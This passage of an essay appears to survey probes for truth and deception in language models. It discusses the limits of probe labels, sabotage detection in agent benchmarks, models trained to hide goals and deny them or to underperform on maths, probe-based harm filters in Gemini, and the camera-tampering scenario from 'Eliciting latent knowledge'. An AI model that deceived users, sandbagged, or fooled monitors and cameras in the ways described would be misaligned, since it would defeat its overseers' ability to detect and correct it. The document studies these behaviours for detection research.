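A probe trained on one form of truth does not always work on another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B and measured AUROC, the chance that a positive example outscores a negative one (0.5 for guessing). Probes for five types of truth worked well on one another's examples. Probes trained on sycophancy, where the model tells users what they want to hear, did not work on those five types, and probes trained on another kind of lying scored about 0.28, so they tended to rank truths below falsehoods. The mismatch with sycophancy was smaller in models without chat training, so this training can affect which statements a model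 treats alike.

In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on questions about popular misconceptions scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets together gave much better results, both in that paper and in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, which concludes that some directions for truth work across all the domains it covers.

Such directions exist, but that doesn't show that the model has one category of truth. Suppose one feature separates true from false statements about cities and is 0 for everything else, and another does the same for flattery. The sum of the two features separates true from false statements in both sets, and a probe trained on both sets would find it. Similarly, a probe trained on PropBank's Arg2 label has to put unrelated roles in one class. A direction found by joint training would be better evidence of a single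 category if it also separated true from false statements of a kind absent from the training data.

### What counts as a deceptive case?

A deception probe needs examples of a model deceiving someone, and it is hard to tell which examples qualify. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this difficulty is the main obstacle to progress. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something, and they identify three ways a label can be wrong.

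The behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any idea of what they will think. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may just be carrying out a trained response. To find out, researchers have to change what the user seems to know and see whether the model adapts.

The model may also be role-playing. In one example from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him everything was secure and described its own rigid posture and level gaze, as a novelist might. MASK would count the answer as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such a prompt, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

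This doubt also applies to a scenario used to test linear probes in *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). The model plays a trading bot that receives an illegal tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. A probe may well separate denials from honest answers. But according to Smith and colleagues, it is unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone or following an instruction to play a deceptive character, so we couldn't infer from a high detection rate how the probe would do on a model that was deceiving its actual users.

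Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. A dataset that labelled its statement "I am Qwen" as a lie might be training the probe on sincere statements mislabelled as lies.

Researchers often settle such questions with a rule, as treebank guidelines do. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses the Liars' Bench dataset, in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and then gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Anyone can apply this rule, but it counts role-play as lying and leaves out deception that nobody asked for. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, also points out that some models can reliably mislead people without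 saying anything false, which a probe for false statements is not designed to catch.

The examples used to train a probe can also share something besides deception. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest and false answers to geography questions. The probe then perfectly separated honest from false answers about science and history. But all the lies came from the same prompt format, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the format. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that deception probes were fragile when the style of the text changed. Training on several styles raised the average AUROC to about 0.98 on styles the probes had not seen, so this fragility came from the narrow training examples rather than the model's representations.

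### Knowing falsehoods

The strongest results so far come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026), which trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, statements the model believes to be false, rather than deception. This target leaves out intent and misleading truths. *Telling FIBS* counts a model as believing something if the context clearly states it, if the model states it when nothing pushes it to do otherwise, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it.

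Their dataset has 163,016 conversations, most of which end with a question like "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. In nearly all of them, the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the text or a well-known fact. People or other models can therefore label the falsehood without examining the model under study, much as annotators label a sentence.

The researchers look for sabotage by testing whether an answer about it is true. After each step an AI agent takes, they insert the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". If the agent has been working on a hidden task, answering "No" would be a lie.

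They tested this on SHADE-Arena, a set of scenarios in which an agent has instructions to complete a harmful side task while appearing to do ordinary work. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that monitored the agent's actions. On another set, BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The gap was wider at a threshold that flagged only 1% of innocent steps. At that threshold, with the largest Qwen model as the agent, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did.

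These are impressive results for a method that takes so little compute, but the comparison isn't quite even. The monitors were not given the agent's system prompt or its reasoning, while the probe used vectors that the agent had computed with its instructions in context. The probe couldn't have done so well just by detecting a side task, because steps taken before the sabotage began were labelled innocent. The agents were also following orders, so Smith and colleagues' question about role-play remains open.

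Hollinsworth and colleagues then tried cases that nobody could label from the text alone. They used eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two of these models can give the same denial, but it is a lie only from the one that has the goal. For five of the eight, the probes separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC between 90.4% and 99.7%.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, had been more pessimistic about such models. All the detectors he tested that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to hide a belief than on models prompted to lie. The two papers disagree even though seven of Hollinsworth and colleagues' eight models came from Cooney's work. Better probes and more training data may explain the difference. But Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's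 written reasoning, which may have removed the harder ones. Their probes also did no better overall than comparing how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked if it had been truthful.

One of the failures bears on the labels. The researchers trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with users on a free plan. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. With free users, it caught only 2% of the false denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users "believes" it has no hidden goal.

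That reading is reasonable, since the model doesn't act on the goal with those users. But labels can't test a probe if researchers change them whenever the probe disagrees, so researchers need separate evidence about what the model believes. They had some for another model, which was trained to do badly at maths on purpose. The probe scored only 63% at first, but 93% once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Unlike the dispute over how to tag *worth*, this one concerns a fact about the model that the probe was supposed to discover.

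### Harm probes in production

A harm probe doesn't need to find out what a model believes. Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes their development. The category comes from a decision about which requests to block. Attackers' requests look much like those from people who defend computer systems, so the researchers included harmless requests that resemble attacks among their negative examples.

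Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. A simple probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose it gives 5 to each token of an attack and −1 to every other token. If 10 of a prompt's 20 tokens belong to the attack, the average is 2 and the probe flags the prompt. If the same 10 tokens are in a prompt of 10,000, the average is −0.99 and the probe misses the attack. Kramár and colleagues designed new probes that instead use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text. They report that this helps with long prompts, but that probes also need varied training data to handle other changes.

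They got the best results by using a probe to classify the clear cases and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the uncertain ones. When Gemini handled about 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars are wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a similar benefit from combining a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with a small separate classifier, for exchanges related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Combining them helped because they tended to make different mistakes.

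The probe can work even if Gemini has no category of harmful requests. It only needs to give high scores to requests that Google wants to block and low scores to the rest, and it might do this by relying on the names of hacking tools, a hostile tone and many other signs.

### When the model's terms don't translate

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked what happens when a model represents the world in terms quite unlike ours. In their thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose video looks best. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture. The model must somehow represent the tampering to predict the video, but people watching the video can't see the tampering.

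One could train a second part of the model, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using people's answers for simple cases that they fully understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both learn these answers perfectly. The direct translator reports where the diamond is according to the model's internal state, while the human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. They differ only when the video fools people, which is when the answer matters and nobody can provide a correct label.

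A truth probe is a small reporter of this kind. A probe that tracks Levinstein and Herrmann's "believed by most people" instead of truth corresponds to the human simulator, and the probes that followed Alice's opinion are a crude real example of the same problem.

The direct translator doesn't need the model to share our categories. The model might record only what is at each point in space, with no representation of where a diamond is. A reporter could still search all the points and answer in our terms. Similarly, black and white discs could be recovered from Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" by taking into account whose turn it was. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues wrote the report, calls learning to map the model's representations to our terms the core difficulty.

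However, the mapping can be long. If a model represented the world as atoms, a reporter would need a complicated calculation to say how many people were in a room, and imitating a person's answer might be simpler to learn. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, where the model's terms are neither more detailed nor more general than ours and may have no short description. A linear probe would translate such terms poorly. Their report is a theoretical argument about the worst case, and they say that today's models might use mostly human concepts.

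### How far does the parallel with grammar go?

Probes for grammar and probes for deception both start from human labels, and their accuracy shows only that those labels are decodable. Linguists have several explicit schemes for annotating the same sentences, so Kuznetsov and Gurevych could change only the labels. No study described here has done this with deception, although definitions of deception clearly disagree. The table applies two of these definitions to cases from this section.

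| Case | Knowing falsehood (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Strategic deception (Smith and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake | no | no |
| A true answer meant to mislead | no | yes |
| The secret agent's assurance to the President | yes, since it contradicts the prompt | unclear |
| Wrong answers for users named Alice, after fine-tuning | depends on what the model believes | probably not |
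| An agent denying its hidden task to avoid being caught | yes | yes |

Researchers could label one set of conversations twice, once for knowing falsehoods and once for intent to deceive, then train the same probe on each set of labels and compare the results. Software can convert between UD and SUD annotations, but no rule could derive the second set of labels from the first, because labels for knowing falsehoods don't record intent.

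The labels also depend on different things. An annotator can tag a sentence without knowing which model will read it. A truth label depends on the world, and the human category is better justified here than in the choice of syntactic heads, since whether Tripoli is in Libya isn't a matter of convention. A deception label depends on the beliefs and aims of the model under study, because the same denial can be a lie from one model and honest from another. But the researcher hoped to learn those beliefs and aims from the probe.

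A mismatch between a probe's label and what the probe tracks matters more for some uses than others. If a deception probe was tracking the format of the prompt, the explanation "the model gave this answer because it was trying to deceive us" is wrong. A monitor can still use the probe for as long as deception and that format occur together. Monitoring therefore requires less than explaining an answer or claiming that a model has learned parts of speech, both of which require the probe to track the category itself.

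Even so, reliable prediction is hard to achieve when the target is rare. Suppose that one step in 1,000 is sabotage, and that a probe catches 90% of sabotage and flags 1% of innocent steps. In 100,000 steps, the probe will raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in real use.

The monitor's advantage disappears on new examples where the label no longer matches whatever the probe was tracking. Levinstein and Herrmann's truth probes failed on negated sentences, Kumar's deception probes on new styles, and the early Gemini probes on long prompts. People could see these failures because they could label the new examples, and they largely fixed the deception and Gemini probes with more varied training or a new design.

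They can't do this when they don't know the right label, as with the tampered camera or a new kind of deception that nobody has recognised. A monitor might still work in those cases, but its past accuracy is a weak reason to expect that it will. Evidence that the probe tracks deception itself, and not something that used to accompany it, would be a better reason. An explanation would need the same evidence.
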